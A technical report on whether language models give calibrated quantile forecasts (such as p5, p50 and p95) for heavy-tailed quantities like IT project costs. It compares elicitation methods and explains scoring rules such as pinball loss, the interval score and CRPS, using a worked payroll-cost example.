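# Are language models calibrated when asked for quantiles of heavy-tailed quantities?

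## What is a calibrated quantile of a heavy-tailed quantity?

A quantile forecast gives several values for an unknown number, each tied to a probability, instead of a single best guess. Decision analysts were collecting such forecasts from people by the late 1960s. People now also ask for them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models readily produce them. We can test these forecasts by comparing them with the true values. The upper values matter a great deal for costs, durations and case counts, where a few outcomes are far larger than the rest.

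Suppose a city council wants to replace its payroll software, and its finance officer asks a model for the p5, p50 and p95 of the project's cost. The cost should have a 5% chance of falling below the p5, a 50% chance of falling below the p50 (the median), and a 95% chance of falling below the p95. In general, a quantile is the value that a quantity should fall below with a stated probability; older papers call it a fractile. The p5 and p95 are the bounds of a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the officer budgets for the p50 and holds the difference between the p50 and the p95 in reserve, a p95 that is too low will make the reserve run out more than 5% of the time.

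A single overrun doesn't show that a p95 was wrong, since costs should exceed the p95 one time in twenty. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, which is that on average 95% of true values should lie below the stated p95, 50% below the p50, and likewise for other quantiles. The share of true values above a quantile is its exceedance rate, so a calibrated p95 has an exceedance rate of 5%. Coverage, the share of true values inside an interval, is a weaker check because a 90% interval can have exactly 90% coverage with every miss above it. Costs would then exceed the p95 10% of the time, twice as often as the finance officer should expect.

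Checking a tail also takes many questions. With 20 independent questions, a calibrated p95 has a 36% chance of never being exceeded. With 100, the expected number of exceedances is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2, so any count from 1 to 9 is consistent with calibration.

A calibrated forecast may not be useful, because its intervals can be very wide. Sharpness is how narrow the stated intervals are, and it depends only on the forecast. The standard aim, which Bosse and colleagues adopt from earlier statistical work, is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

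### Heavy tails and the mirrored interval

In probability theory, a heavy tail is one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. This report uses "heavy-tailed" a little more loosely, for any right-skewed quantity whose rare large values are many times its median.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply. Two numbers determine the distribution: the median m and the standard deviation s of the logarithm. Each quantile is m × exp(z × s), where z is the matching point on the standard normal curve, −1.645 for the p5 and +1.645 for the p95. If the payroll project has a median cost of 100 (in thousands) and s = 1, its p5 is about 19 and its p95 about 518. The mean is m × exp(s²/2), or about 165, which is well above the median because the large outcomes raise it.

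A Pareto quantity has an even heavier tail. For x above some threshold k, the chance of exceeding x is (k/x)^a, where the shape a determines how quickly the tail thins out. Doubling x always divides this chance by the same factor, so with a = 1.3, 41% of the outcomes above any level beyond k also exceed twice that level. In the lognormal example, this share falls as the level rises, from 34% at a cost of 200 to 15% at a cost of 800.

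Real project costs can look more like the Pareto. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, divided actual by estimated cost for 4,677 IT projects. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. The mean was 1.8 and the maximum was 280.4, from a small workflow job that was budgeted at 1,500 dollars and cost 425,000. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the ratios fitted a Pareto tail with a shape of about 1.3. Such a tail has a finite mean but no finite variance, so "plus or minus one standard deviation" has no stable meaning there. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues began the fit further out, at cut-offs between roughly 7 and 19 times the estimate, the shape fell below 1, which means the tail has no finite mean either. A good reason to ask for a p95 is that every distribution has one, even when its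 mean and variance are not finite.

Suppose a forecaster gets the payroll project's p5 (19) and median (100) right, then assumes that the cost could be off by just as much in the other direction. The median is 81 above the lower bound, so the forecaster sets the upper bound at 181. Under the true distribution, about 28% of outcomes are above 181, instead of the intended 5%, so the "90%" interval covers only about 67% of outcomes. All the extra misses are above the interval, because the share below it is still the correct 5%.

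Someone who looked only at coverage would see 67% and advise wider intervals all round. That is the wrong advice here: the lower bound is fine and the upper one needs to be nearly three times as high. (Mirroring the other way, from a correct p95 of 518, gives a lower bound of −318, and most people would notice a negative cost.)

The p5 and p95 are symmetric around the median in ratio terms, since the median is 5.2 times the p5 and the p95 is 5.2 times the median. A blog post on human judgement, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), accordingly advises people to do their interval arithmetic on the log scale whenever the quantity must be positive. Its example is a first range of 20,000 to 100,000 for an American football player's career passing yardage. The post puts the centre of that range at the geometric mean, about 45,000, rather than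 the simple average of 60,000.

### Location error and spread error

An upper bound can be too low because the whole forecast is centered too low (a location error) or because the forecast is too narrow (a spread error). The table applies several forecasts to the same payroll project, whose true median is 100 and log standard deviation is 1. The percentages follow from the lognormal formula.

| Forecast | p5 | p50 | p95 | Outcomes below p5 | Outcomes above p50 | Outcomes above p95 | Coverage |
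|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 19 | 100 | 518 | 5% | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| Centre at half the true median | 10 | 50 | 259 | 1% | 76% | 17% | 82% |
| Half the true log spread | 44 | 100 | 228 | 20.5% | 50% | 20.5% | 59% |
| Mirrored around the median | 19 | 100 | 181 | 5% | 50% | 28% | 67% |

All the faulty forecasts have too many outcomes above the p95, but each needs a different correction. Checking the p50 and the p5 as well distinguishes them. When the centre is too low, far more than half of the outcomes exceed the p50. When the spread is too small, the p50 is fine, but too many outcomes fall below the p5 as well as above the p95. The mirrored forecast passes at the p5 and the p50 and fails only at the p95, so its spread is wrong only in the upper half. An evaluation that records only whether each outcome fell inside or outside the interval cannot distinguish these errors.

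When a forecast gives a full distribution, statisticians make the same diagnosis with the probability integral transform (PIT), the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome landed. Calibrated forecasts give PIT values that are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) note that a histogram of PIT values is U-shaped when forecasts are too narrow, hump-shaped when they are too wide, and steadily sloped when they are biased.

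Pooling can make errors harder to diagnose, though. If a forecaster's centre is far too low on some questions and far too high on others, outcomes land at both ends of the pooled histogram, which looks the same as a spread error. And if one shock drives many outcomes, a single location error shows up as a long run of misses on the same side. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applied work because forecasts, and so their PIT values, are often correlated.

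### Facts, future outcomes and populations

A request for a p5 and a p95 can concern quite different things, and the wording does not always make clear which.

A quantile may express uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as the population of Canada in 1973 or the shortest distance from England to Australia. Both examples come from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of this research. The interval describes only the ignorance of whoever answers, so anyone who knows the number should give an interval of almost no width. To check calibration, we ask about many different facts and count how often the intervals contain the true values. The choice of facts matters because, as Lichtenstein and colleagues warn, a short list may contain too many "deceptive" items, on which most people go wrong in the same direction. Famous facts may also appear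 so often in a language model's training text that the test measures recall more than the model's sense of what it does not know.

The payroll project concerns a future outcome, and some of the spread would remain however much the forecaster knew. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken point out in *Better Sure than Safe?* that running the same software project again, even with nothing learned in between, would take a different amount of effort each time. Outside a simulation, we can't rerun a project from the same starting point, so we can observe only one of those runs. A fair check therefore needs forecasts made before the outcomes occur, and many outcomes that don't all depend on the same event.

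A request may also concern the spread of a population, for example the p95 of the cost ratio across all IT projects. Here the right answer is itself a number in the data: sort the 4,677 ratios and read off the one with 5% of projects above it. One answer can be right or wrong on its own, with no need for a hundred others. (The share of students who prefer bourbon to Scotch, a favourite question in the early experiments, is about a population too, but it has a single true value and so belongs with the fixed facts.)

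Confusing a population's spread with uncertainty about a single case or the typical case produces errors that a calibration check may not catch. *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) describes an estimator who knows that 90% of past projects of some type took less than 1,000 work-hours and gives 1,000 as the p90 for every new one. Those p90s are calibrated as long as the mix of projects stays the same, but they are useless for telling a risky project from a safe one, because the estimator has given the population's spread instead of judging the project at hand. The opposite error is to answer a question about the population with one's uncertainty about the typical case. Someone who has seen thousands of projects may know the median to within a few per cent, but an interval that narrow would miss nearly the whole population.

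### What people do when asked for intervals

The method of checking calibration comes from studies of people. Alpert and Raiffa (2013), *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, is a 1969 draft that Cambridge University Press later put online. In it, students, mostly from Harvard Business School, stated quantiles directly for a series of unknown quantities, and the researchers counted how often the true value fell outside the stated range. According to the figures in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, one group's ranges from p1 to p99 missed 46% of the true values, when calibrated ranges would have missed 2%. Two other groups missed 39% on their first ten quantities and still missed 23% after feedback and a plea to spread their extreme values. The review found too many misses in nearly all the studies it covered, with 20 to 50% of true values outside ranges meant to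 hold 98%. Some weather forecasters who predicted the next day's high temperature were a notable exception.

Most of those counts combine the two tails. A count from weather forecasters in a 1971 study separates them. 25% of outcomes fell below the forecasters' p7, where 7% should have, and 25% fell above their p79, where 21% should have. The excess was mostly at the bottom, so human overconfidence does not always show up as too many outcomes above the upper quantile.

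Software effort is closer to the payroll case. Jørgensen and colleagues found that students' 90% intervals for the activities in 13 projects contained the actual effort 62% of the time on average. In three industrial projects, developers gave a minimum and a maximum that the effort was "very unlikely" to fall outside, and these ranges contained the actual effort 33%, 44% and 21% of the time. When the ranges missed, the actual effort was below the minimum only slightly more often than above the maximum in the industrial projects, and the reverse was true for the students.

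The misses in a companion experiment look far more lopsided. Twenty professionals each gave a 90% interval for the effort spent on one finished project, which had taken about 2,400 hours. Eighteen of the intervals missed, all because the maximum was too low. Since all twenty intervals were for the same project, the experiment can't show whether the professionals misjudge upper tails in general or all left out the same work on this project. The paper suggests forgotten activities as a possible cause.

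Feedback did not make the intervals wide enough. In data that Jørgensen used in 2019, software professionals learned the true effort after each of 30 tasks. Some gave a minimum and a maximum for each task, and the hit rate of their 90% intervals still fell an average of 24 percentage points short of 90%. Others stated the probability that the effort would lie between half and double their estimate. Their hit rate was within 2 points of the probability they stated, but their intervals were wider.

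Overconfidence may be only part of the explanation. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen had 62 developers estimate the same small system, half of them with 98% intervals and half with 80% intervals. Records of past projects implied that the 98% intervals should be about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% intervals. The median width, relative to the estimate, was 0.44 for the 98% intervals and 0.40 for the 80% intervals. Jørgensen concludes that the developers more or less ignored the percentage.

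In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models, using questions with fixed factual answers from finance, medicine and general knowledge. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both long superseded, for intervals at confidence levels from 60 to 95%, and found no correlation between the level requested and the length of the interval. They leave open whether the models did not understand what a confidence level means or could not adjust their answers to an instruction about it.

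## How are quantiles obtained from a language model?

The simplest way to get quantiles from a language model is to ask for two bounds at a given confidence level, as Bahaj and colleagues did. Researchers also ask for several percentiles, the chance of exceeding a threshold, or the parameters of a distribution. Other methods ask only for the quantity itself and treat the spread of the numbers the model could give as the forecast.

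In the table, a stated belief is simply the uncertainty that a model reports in its answer.

| Method | What comes back | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper bound | Two numbers | Stated belief |
| Five percentiles | Five points on a distribution | Stated belief |
| Threshold probabilities | The chance of exceeding each chosen value | Stated belief |
| Named distribution | A family, such as the lognormal, and its parameters | Stated belief |
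| Repeated sampling | Many single guesses | The model's outputs |
| Token probabilities | A probability for each order of magnitude | The model's outputs |
| Probe on activations | Estimated quantiles of the guesses the model would make | The model's outputs |

### Bounds, percentiles and thresholds

Suppose the finance officer from the payroll example asks a model for a 90% interval and gets 60 to 250 (in thousands). People usually take this to leave 5% of the probability on each side, but nothing in the answer confirms this. The answer also lacks a median, so the officer has to assume a distribution's shape to estimate one. The median is 155 for a normal distribution with these bounds and 122, their geometric mean, for a lognormal.

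Asking for five percentiles removes most of this guesswork. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models written reports on simulated worlds and asked what would happen next in each. They then reran each simulation 1,000 times from the same point to see how often each outcome occurred. The worlds come from Micropolis (an open-source release of the city-building game SimCity), FreeCiv (a Civilization-style strategy game) and Starsim (a disease model). They asked for the p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 for Micropolis and Starsim, and used the p5 and p95 instead of the p10 and p90 for FreeCiv. Their Micropolis prompt defines every percentile in words.

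The prompt also requires that the five values never decrease. If a model gave a p75 of 160 and a p95 of 150, the chance of a cost between 150 and 160 would be minus 20%. Statisticians call such values crossed quantiles, and an evaluator has to sort them or discard the answer.

The simplest way to turn five points into a distribution is to join them with straight lines, so that the chance of staying below a value rises evenly from 25% at the p25 to 50% at the p50, and so on. Lee and colleagues instead score the five points directly. Straight lines distort a heavy tail even when all five points are correct. In the lognormal payroll example, the p75 is 196 and the p95 is 518. A straight line between them puts the p90 at 438, but the true value is 360. Joining the points on the log scale gives 406, which is closer but still too high.

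The percentiles don't show how probability is distributed beyond the outermost one. If the officer ends the curve at the p95 of 518, a cost of 600 becomes impossible, although 5% of the probability belongs above 518. From that p95, a lognormal tail would put the p99 at about 1,020, while a Pareto tail with the shape of 1.3 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for large overruns would put it at about 1,790. The missing tail matters most for averages. In the lognormal example, the 5% of outcomes above the p95 contribute 26% of the expected cost. If a quantity follows a Pareto distribution with shape 1.3 throughout, the top 5% of outcomes contribute half of its expected value.

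Threshold questions can reach further into the tail, because the questioner chooses the values. In FreeCiv, for example, Lee and colleagues asked for the probability that a civilization's territory would be at least 405 at turn 90. Each answer gives one point on the distribution. But the questioner has to know roughly where the tail is, because thresholds in the wrong place will all get probabilities near 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues took many of their thresholds from the simulation, at levels between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the reruns, but a finance officer has no reruns to draw on. A very high threshold may also hint that such values are plausible. And just as quantiles can cross, a model can give a higher probability of exceeding 600 than of exceeding 300.

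Suppose the officer asks about the payroll project in all three ways, each in a separate conversation. The answers below are invented, but each is reasonable by itself.

| Question | Answer (thousands) | Implied chance of costing more than 250 | Implied p95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 60 to 250 | 5% | 250 |
| Five percentiles | p5 = 50, p25 = 80, p50 = 110, p75 = 160, p95 = 300 | 12% | 300 |
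| Chance of exceeding 150, 300 and 600 | 35%, 12% and 4% | 20% | About 560 |

The implied values assume equal tails for the interval and linear interpolation between the points for the other answers. If the officer uses the median of 110 from the percentile answer, the reserve would be 140, 190 or 450, depending on which question came first. A forecaster working from a single distribution could not give all three answers, but a language model generates each one separately, and nothing in the procedure makes them agree.

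The FreeCiv results may show this kind of conflict. Each model's average probability for events that occurred in about 2% of the reruns was between 13 and 34%, far too high. Yet the same models tended to set their upper percentiles too low in the same games. The two sets contain different questions, and the researchers picked the rare events for being rare, so this is not a direct test of consistency. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that overestimates tail probabilities will also set its p95s too high.

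### Parameters of a named distribution

A model can also describe its whole distribution by naming a family of distributions and giving two numbers. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) lets models choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution (the last for proportions) and then fill in the parameters. For a lognormal, these are mu, the logarithm of the median, and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. For the payroll project, mu would be 4.6 and sigma would be 1.

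It is easy to make mistakes on the log scale. In their prompt, Renda and colleagues warn the model that writing mu = 30 for a median of 30 dollars gives a median of about 10 trillion dollars. They instruct it to calculate exp(mu) and compare the result with the intended median. Smaller errors are harder to notice. For the payroll project, a sigma of 0.5 instead of 1 would give the forecast in the previous section's table that has half the true log spread.

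They also tried asking for a mean and a standard deviation, which avoids logarithms. An example in that prompt gives the average revenue of small businesses a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150, in thousands of dollars. A lognormal distribution with these values has a median of 214, a p5 of 86 and a p95 of 534, while a normal distribution has a p5 of 3 and a p95 of 497. The quantiles therefore depend on which family is chosen. A p99 or a p99.9 can also be calculated from a named distribution, but these far values come from the formula. They will be too low if the formula is lognormal and the quantity has a Pareto tail.

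*OpenEstimate* asks models to estimate population statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes, so its prompts request uncertainty about the population value and exclude variation between individuals. That wording would not suit the payroll project, which is a single case.

Renda and colleagues compared asking GPT-4o and o4-mini for a distribution's parameters, for five quantiles, and for a mean and standard deviation. The format had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. This is some evidence that the format matters less than the contradictions above might suggest, but both models are old and the comparison did not examine the upper tail separately.

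### The spread of a model's own outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Asking the same question again can therefore produce a different number. If the question is asked 100 times, the p95 of the replies is near the fifth largest.

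The meaning of this p95 depends on the question. Suppose a model has learned exactly the right distribution for the payroll project's cost, with a median of 100 and a p95 of 518. If the officer asks for its median estimate, it should reply 100 every time. The p95 of the replies is then also 100, and the true cost has a 50% chance of exceeding it. To get 518 by sampling, the officer would need to ask for one possible cost each time, and the model would need to produce high and low costs at the right rates.

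The spread also depends on software settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle every reply is the same, even though the project is no more certain. Sampling also estimates the far tail poorly, since a set of 100 independent replies has a 37% chance of containing nothing above the model's own p99.

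A model's stated percentiles can imply a narrower or wider spread than its sampled guesses show. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't require the number it writes after "p95=" to match the 95th percentile of its guesses, and neither number has to match real-world data.

Token probabilities can give a whole distribution without repeated sampling. If the question asks only for the power of ten, the model can answer with a single digit: 4 for costs from 10,000 to 100,000, 5 for costs from 100,000 to a million, and so on. The model's probabilities for the digits are then the distribution over powers of ten. This works less well if the model writes out the full number, because a first digit of 1 could begin 100 or 1,000,000.

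This method gives only coarse quantiles. For the payroll project, perfect probabilities would be about 49% for the digit 4, 49% for the digit 5, and 1% each for 3 and 6. The p95 lies somewhere in the range for the digit 5, which covers a factor of ten. Spreading that 49% evenly on the log scale puts the p95 at about 830,000, but the true value is 518,000. The method also requires access to the token probabilities, which not every provider offers. For models that reason in writing before they answer, the result also depends on when the probabilities are read. Once a model has written that the cost is probably in the hundreds of thousands, it may put nearly all the probability on the digit 5, which would hide the uncertainty that existed before the reasoning.

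### Reading quantiles from activations

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked whether one can learn the spread of a model's guesses before the model writes any. Autoregression is the token-by-token writing described above. They used a probe, a small separate network that predicts something about a model from its internal activations.

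Most of their experiments use Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023 that writes each digit as its own token. They gave it series of numbers separated by commas and drew 100 predictions of the next number for each series. The series were synthetic, including waves, bell shapes and random noise. The smallest scale was between −1 and 1, and the largest was between −10,000 and 10,000. A combined set held about 66,000 series. The researchers also recorded the activations at the last input token in the final eight layers. Each layer supplies 4,096 numbers, so the probe receives 32,768.

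Errors on numbers in the thousands would outweigh errors on numbers near 1, so Piskorz and colleagues split the probe into two parts. One part predicts the order of magnitude of the model's answer, and the other predicts the answer divided by that power of ten. The probe picked the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On series between −1 and 1, its mean squared error for the model's median prediction was 0.006. Using the average of the input series as the prediction gave 0.035, and using its last value gave 0.087.

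To estimate the spread, Piskorz and colleagues trained the probe to predict seven quantiles, from the p2.5 to the p97.5, using the 100 sampled predictions as targets. The predicted distance between the p25 and the p75, divided by the median, closely matched the same ratio in the samples. They describe the wider intervals as well calibrated too, though somewhat less so on data unlike the probe's training data. Each quantile has its own output, and the training loss sums their separate errors with no penalty for crossing, so the predicted p95 can fall below the p75.

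The results show that the model's activations contain information about the spread of its guesses before it writes the first digit, and that one pass through the model can replace many samples. But the probe was trained on the model's own samples, so if those are too narrowly spread, even a perfect probe will give intervals that are too narrow. The synthetic series are also very different from project costs. With 100 samples, only two or three lie above the p97.5, so the probe has little to learn from in the tail. The method also needs access to activations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

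### Unusable answers and wrong ones

Models sometimes fail to give a usable answer. In Micropolis, Lee and colleagues could use 14,319 of 14,400 percentile answers overall, but only 92% of those from one small model, GPT-5 Nano. Another model, o4-mini, declined four of eight FreeCiv prompts that contained 38 to 48 percentile questions each. The researchers then limited these prompts to 20 questions. They drop missing percentile answers from the score, which makes a model look better than it is if it tends to fail on the hardest questions.

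Unit errors are rarer but distort results more. In tests of different Micropolis prompts, three bad replies among 10,800 calls raised one prompt's average error from 0.065 to 216. The faults included traffic figures in the wrong units and a city's population repeated as the answer for other quantities. Lee and colleagues then excluded any answer whose median was impossible in the game, such as an average pollution above 255. Renda and colleagues excluded an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from their main analysis because it misread units and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

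Real-world heavy-tailed quantities rarely have a ceiling like Micropolis's 255 that could expose an answer in the wrong units. The shape of the answer doesn't expose the error either, because writing dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies every percentile by 1,000 and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The officer would have to compare the median with something known, such as the cost of the old system.

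Copied examples are the hardest to detect because they look like ordinary answers. The yes/no prompts in *ForecastBench-Sim* show the required format with two sample probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 on 24.5% of questions when it received one question per prompt, and on 1.9% when it received two. GPT-4.1 also often copied the sample answers.

The percentile prompts also include sample values. One line has 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and the next has 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Both lines are symmetric around the median, so a model that imitated their spacing would produce the mirrored interval from the previous section. The copying counts concern yes/no questions, so they can't show whether this happens. The lognormal example in *OpenEstimate* avoids the risk by giving home prices a p5 of 280, a median of 420 and a p95 of 680. Its upper side is slightly longer than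 its lower side even when both are measured as ratios to the median.

### How much the prompt matters

Lee and colleagues ran 11 versions of the Micropolis percentile prompt on all 24 models. Their error score is zero when a model's five percentiles match those of the reruns. The error changed most when they varied how much of the city's history the report included. With a full history, sampled every four turns, the average error was 0.065. Without any history it was 0.115, and with only the last two yearly entries it was 0.119. A full history with one entry per year did as well as the one sampled every four turns.

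A longer preamble helped less, lowering the error from 0.065 to 0.055. It included the name of the scoring rule, a warning that intervals lose points for being too narrow or too wide, facts about the simulation, and the rule that values must not decrease as the percentile rises. Because the test didn't separate these additions, it doesn't show that naming the scoring rule improves forecasts. Labelling each question by its subject and date instead of a number made no clear difference to the error but raised the share of unreadable answers from 0.4% to 1.8%.

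The number of questions per prompt had a stronger effect on yes/no questions about rare events. Eight models overestimated the probability of these events by an average of 15 percentage points when asked one question at a time, and by 7 points when asked 50 at once. Copying explains at most part of this, because the gap between one and two questions per prompt remained after the researchers removed every answer of exactly 0.65. The evidence for percentiles is mixed. In Micropolis, 4 questions per prompt gave about the same error as 20 and cost three times as much. In FreeCiv, the error was 0.52 with single questions and 0.65 with groups, but the two runs were on different days and differed in other ways.

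Individual models moved by up to 13 places out of 24 between versions of the Micropolis percentile prompt, so a ranking from one prompt is weak evidence of which of two models with similar scores is better. All these error scores combine five percentiles, so a better median could lower the score without any improvement in the p90.

Another method is to ask for several estimates in one reply, in the hope that the model will consider more possibilities. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this in about 32,000 calls, mostly on questions whose answer is a probability. In the main format, the model gives five estimates and weights each by how likely it is, and Jhang takes the weighted average. One question was how likely a keen birdwatcher is to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. When asked directly,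 the model answered 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.925%.

The format did not reliably help. Of 45 tests that Jhang had fixed in advance, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth attention, and it was an increase in error. A later experiment compared requests for several estimates with and without weights. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that Bayes' theorem can solve exactly, and by 2.05 points on problems that present the same facts in different wordings. Once a model had written its weights, using them or ignoring them changed the average error by less than 0.07 points. The increase therefore came from the request itself, apparently because it changed which estimates the model wrote.

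Only one of the five original experiments asked for quantities other than probabilities, so these figures don't measure what would happen to a p95. Five weighted guesses at the payroll cost would be a poor source for a distribution because they come from a single reply, in which each guess depends on those before it. Also, if the largest guess has a weight of 10%, as in the birdwatcher example, it is the p95, the p99 and the highest cost that the distribution allows.

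## Which scoring rules detect an error in one tail?

Suppose two forecasters each give the finance officer a 90% interval for the payroll project's cost. Anna gives 19 to 518, the true p5 and p95 in the lognormal example. Ben gives 0 to 360. No cost falls below 0 and 10% of costs exceed 360, so both intervals have exactly 90% coverage. Ben's is narrower (360 wide, against 499), so someone who compared them on coverage and sharpness would choose Ben, even though his p95 is too low. The same problem can arise with right-skewed quantities in general, because the narrowest interval with a given coverage leaves out more probability in the long upper tail than in the short lower one.

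### Counting exceedances

The direct check is to count exceedances separately at each quantile. Outcomes exceed Ben's p95 in 10% of cases and Anna's in the correct 5%.

As we saw, checking a tail takes many questions. To work out how many, suppose we want a one-sided test that wrongly rejects a calibrated p95 at most 5% of the time and catches one with a 10% exceedance rate 80% of the time. The usual normal approximation for the number of questions is

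n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the correct exceedance rate and p₁ is the faulty one. With 5% and 10%, n is about 150. With 1% and 2%, which is the same doubling at the p99, it is about 790. Exact counts do slightly worse, because exceedances come in whole numbers. With 150 questions, the test has to reject at 13 or more exceedances, and it catches the faulty p95 about 75% of the time.

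Large errors take far fewer questions to detect. Outcomes exceed the earlier mirrored forecast's p95 of 181 28% of the time, and 15 questions are enough to catch this. Lee and colleagues found an error of similar size in FreeCiv, where outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' p75s 55.8% of the time instead of 25%. All these question counts assume that outcomes are independent. A hundred questions about the same eight games, or the same recession, carry much less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

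Exceedance rates also don't measure how far outcomes fall from the quantile, and a forecaster can game them. A forecaster who gives a p95 of a trillion for 19 out of 20 projects and zero for the other will have an exceedance rate of 5% without giving the officer any useful information. A score has to reward informative quantiles as well as a correct exceedance rate.

### Pinball loss and the interval score

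Pinball loss does this for a single quantile. If the stated quantile is q, its level is t (0.95 for a p95) and the outcome is y, the loss is

- t × (y − q) when the outcome is above q
- (1 − t) × (q − y) when it is below

For a p95, each unit by which the actual cost exceeds the estimate adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.05. If the payroll project costs 400, a p95 of 181 has a loss of 208 and a p95 of 518 has a loss of about 6.

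This loss rewards honesty. If the officer raises a stated p95 by one unit, the loss rises by 0.05 when the cost turns out lower and falls by 0.95 when it turns out higher. With an exceedance rate of e, the average change is 0.05 × (1 − e) − 0.95 × e = 0.05 − e. Raising the p95 therefore reduces the average loss as long as costs exceed the p95 more than 5% of the time, and increases it after that, so the average loss is lowest at the true p95. Scores are called proper when forecasters can't expect to do better by stating something other than what they believe.

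The interval score applies to a whole interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for an interval from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y, if y is below l) + (2/α) × (y − u, if y is above u)

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. If the cost is 400 and the interval is 19 to 181, the width adds 162 and the miss adds 20 × 219 = 4,380, for a total of 4,542.

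This score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two bounds. When the outcome is inside the interval, the pinball losses are (α/2) × (y − l) and (α/2) × (u − y). They add up to (α/2) × (u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. When the outcome is above u, the sum is larger by y − u, which becomes the penalty when multiplied by 2/α. In the example, the pinball losses are 19.05 at the lower bound and 208.05 at the upper bound, and 20 times their sum is again 4,542.

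An evaluator who has saved the bounds and outcomes can therefore split any interval score into one part for each tail. The table shows both parts for the payroll project, with scores averaged over the true distribution.

| Forecast | 90% interval | Coverage | Score from the lower bound | Score from the upper bound | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (Anna) | 19 to 518 | 90% | 151 | 691 | 842 |
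| All misses above (Ben) | 0 to 360 | 90% | 165 | 758 | 923 |
| Half the true log spread | 44 to 228 | 59% | 189 | 1,009 | 1,197 |
| Mirrored around the median | 19 to 181 | 67% | 151 | 1,186 | 1,337 |

The interval score ranks Anna above Ben, which coverage could not do. Splitting the score by bound also shows that the mirrored forecast's lower bound is fine and that all of its excess score comes from the upper bound.

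In the row for half the true log spread, the forecast is too narrow on both sides, with 20.5% of outcomes beyond each bound. Yet its score is 318 too high at the upper bound and only 37 too high at the lower one, because errors near the lower bound involve small amounts of money. An evaluator who looked only at the split scores could conclude that the forecast fails only at the top, a mistake the exceedance counts would correct.

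Detecting a bad quantile from its score can also take many projects. A p95 of 181 has a smaller pinball loss than a p95 of 518 whenever a project's cost is below about 198, which is 75% of the time. Its loss is smaller by at most 17 on those projects and larger by up to 320 on the others. Telling the two p95s apart by their average pinball loss takes about 85 projects, by the same kind of approximation as before, while counting exceedances takes 15.

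Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, found the same problem in simulated forecasts of daily financial losses. With up to two years of daily data, tests based on average scoring loss had little power against models that understated risk at the most extreme levels, 1% and 2.5%. The tests sometimes found a significant difference in favor of the worse model. Only a small fraction of days help distinguish the better model, so the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes enough of them.

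### From single thresholds to the whole distribution

For yes/no questions, the usual proper score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A distribution gives a probability that the quantity is at most any given threshold, so the Brier score can be computed at every threshold. Under the true payroll distribution, the chance that the cost is at most 250 is 82%. If the cost turns out to be 300, the Brier score at 250 is (0.82 − 0)², or 0.67. At a threshold of 350, the probability is 89% and the outcome is yes, so the score is (0.89 − 1)², or 0.01.

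The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its absolute error.

The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, so researchers can approximate it from a list of quantiles. Bracher and colleagues describe the approximation that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted, the weighted interval score. Teams gave 23 quantiles from the p1 to the p99, and the score is twice their average pinball loss. It splits into the average width of the intervals and separate penalties for outcomes below and above them.

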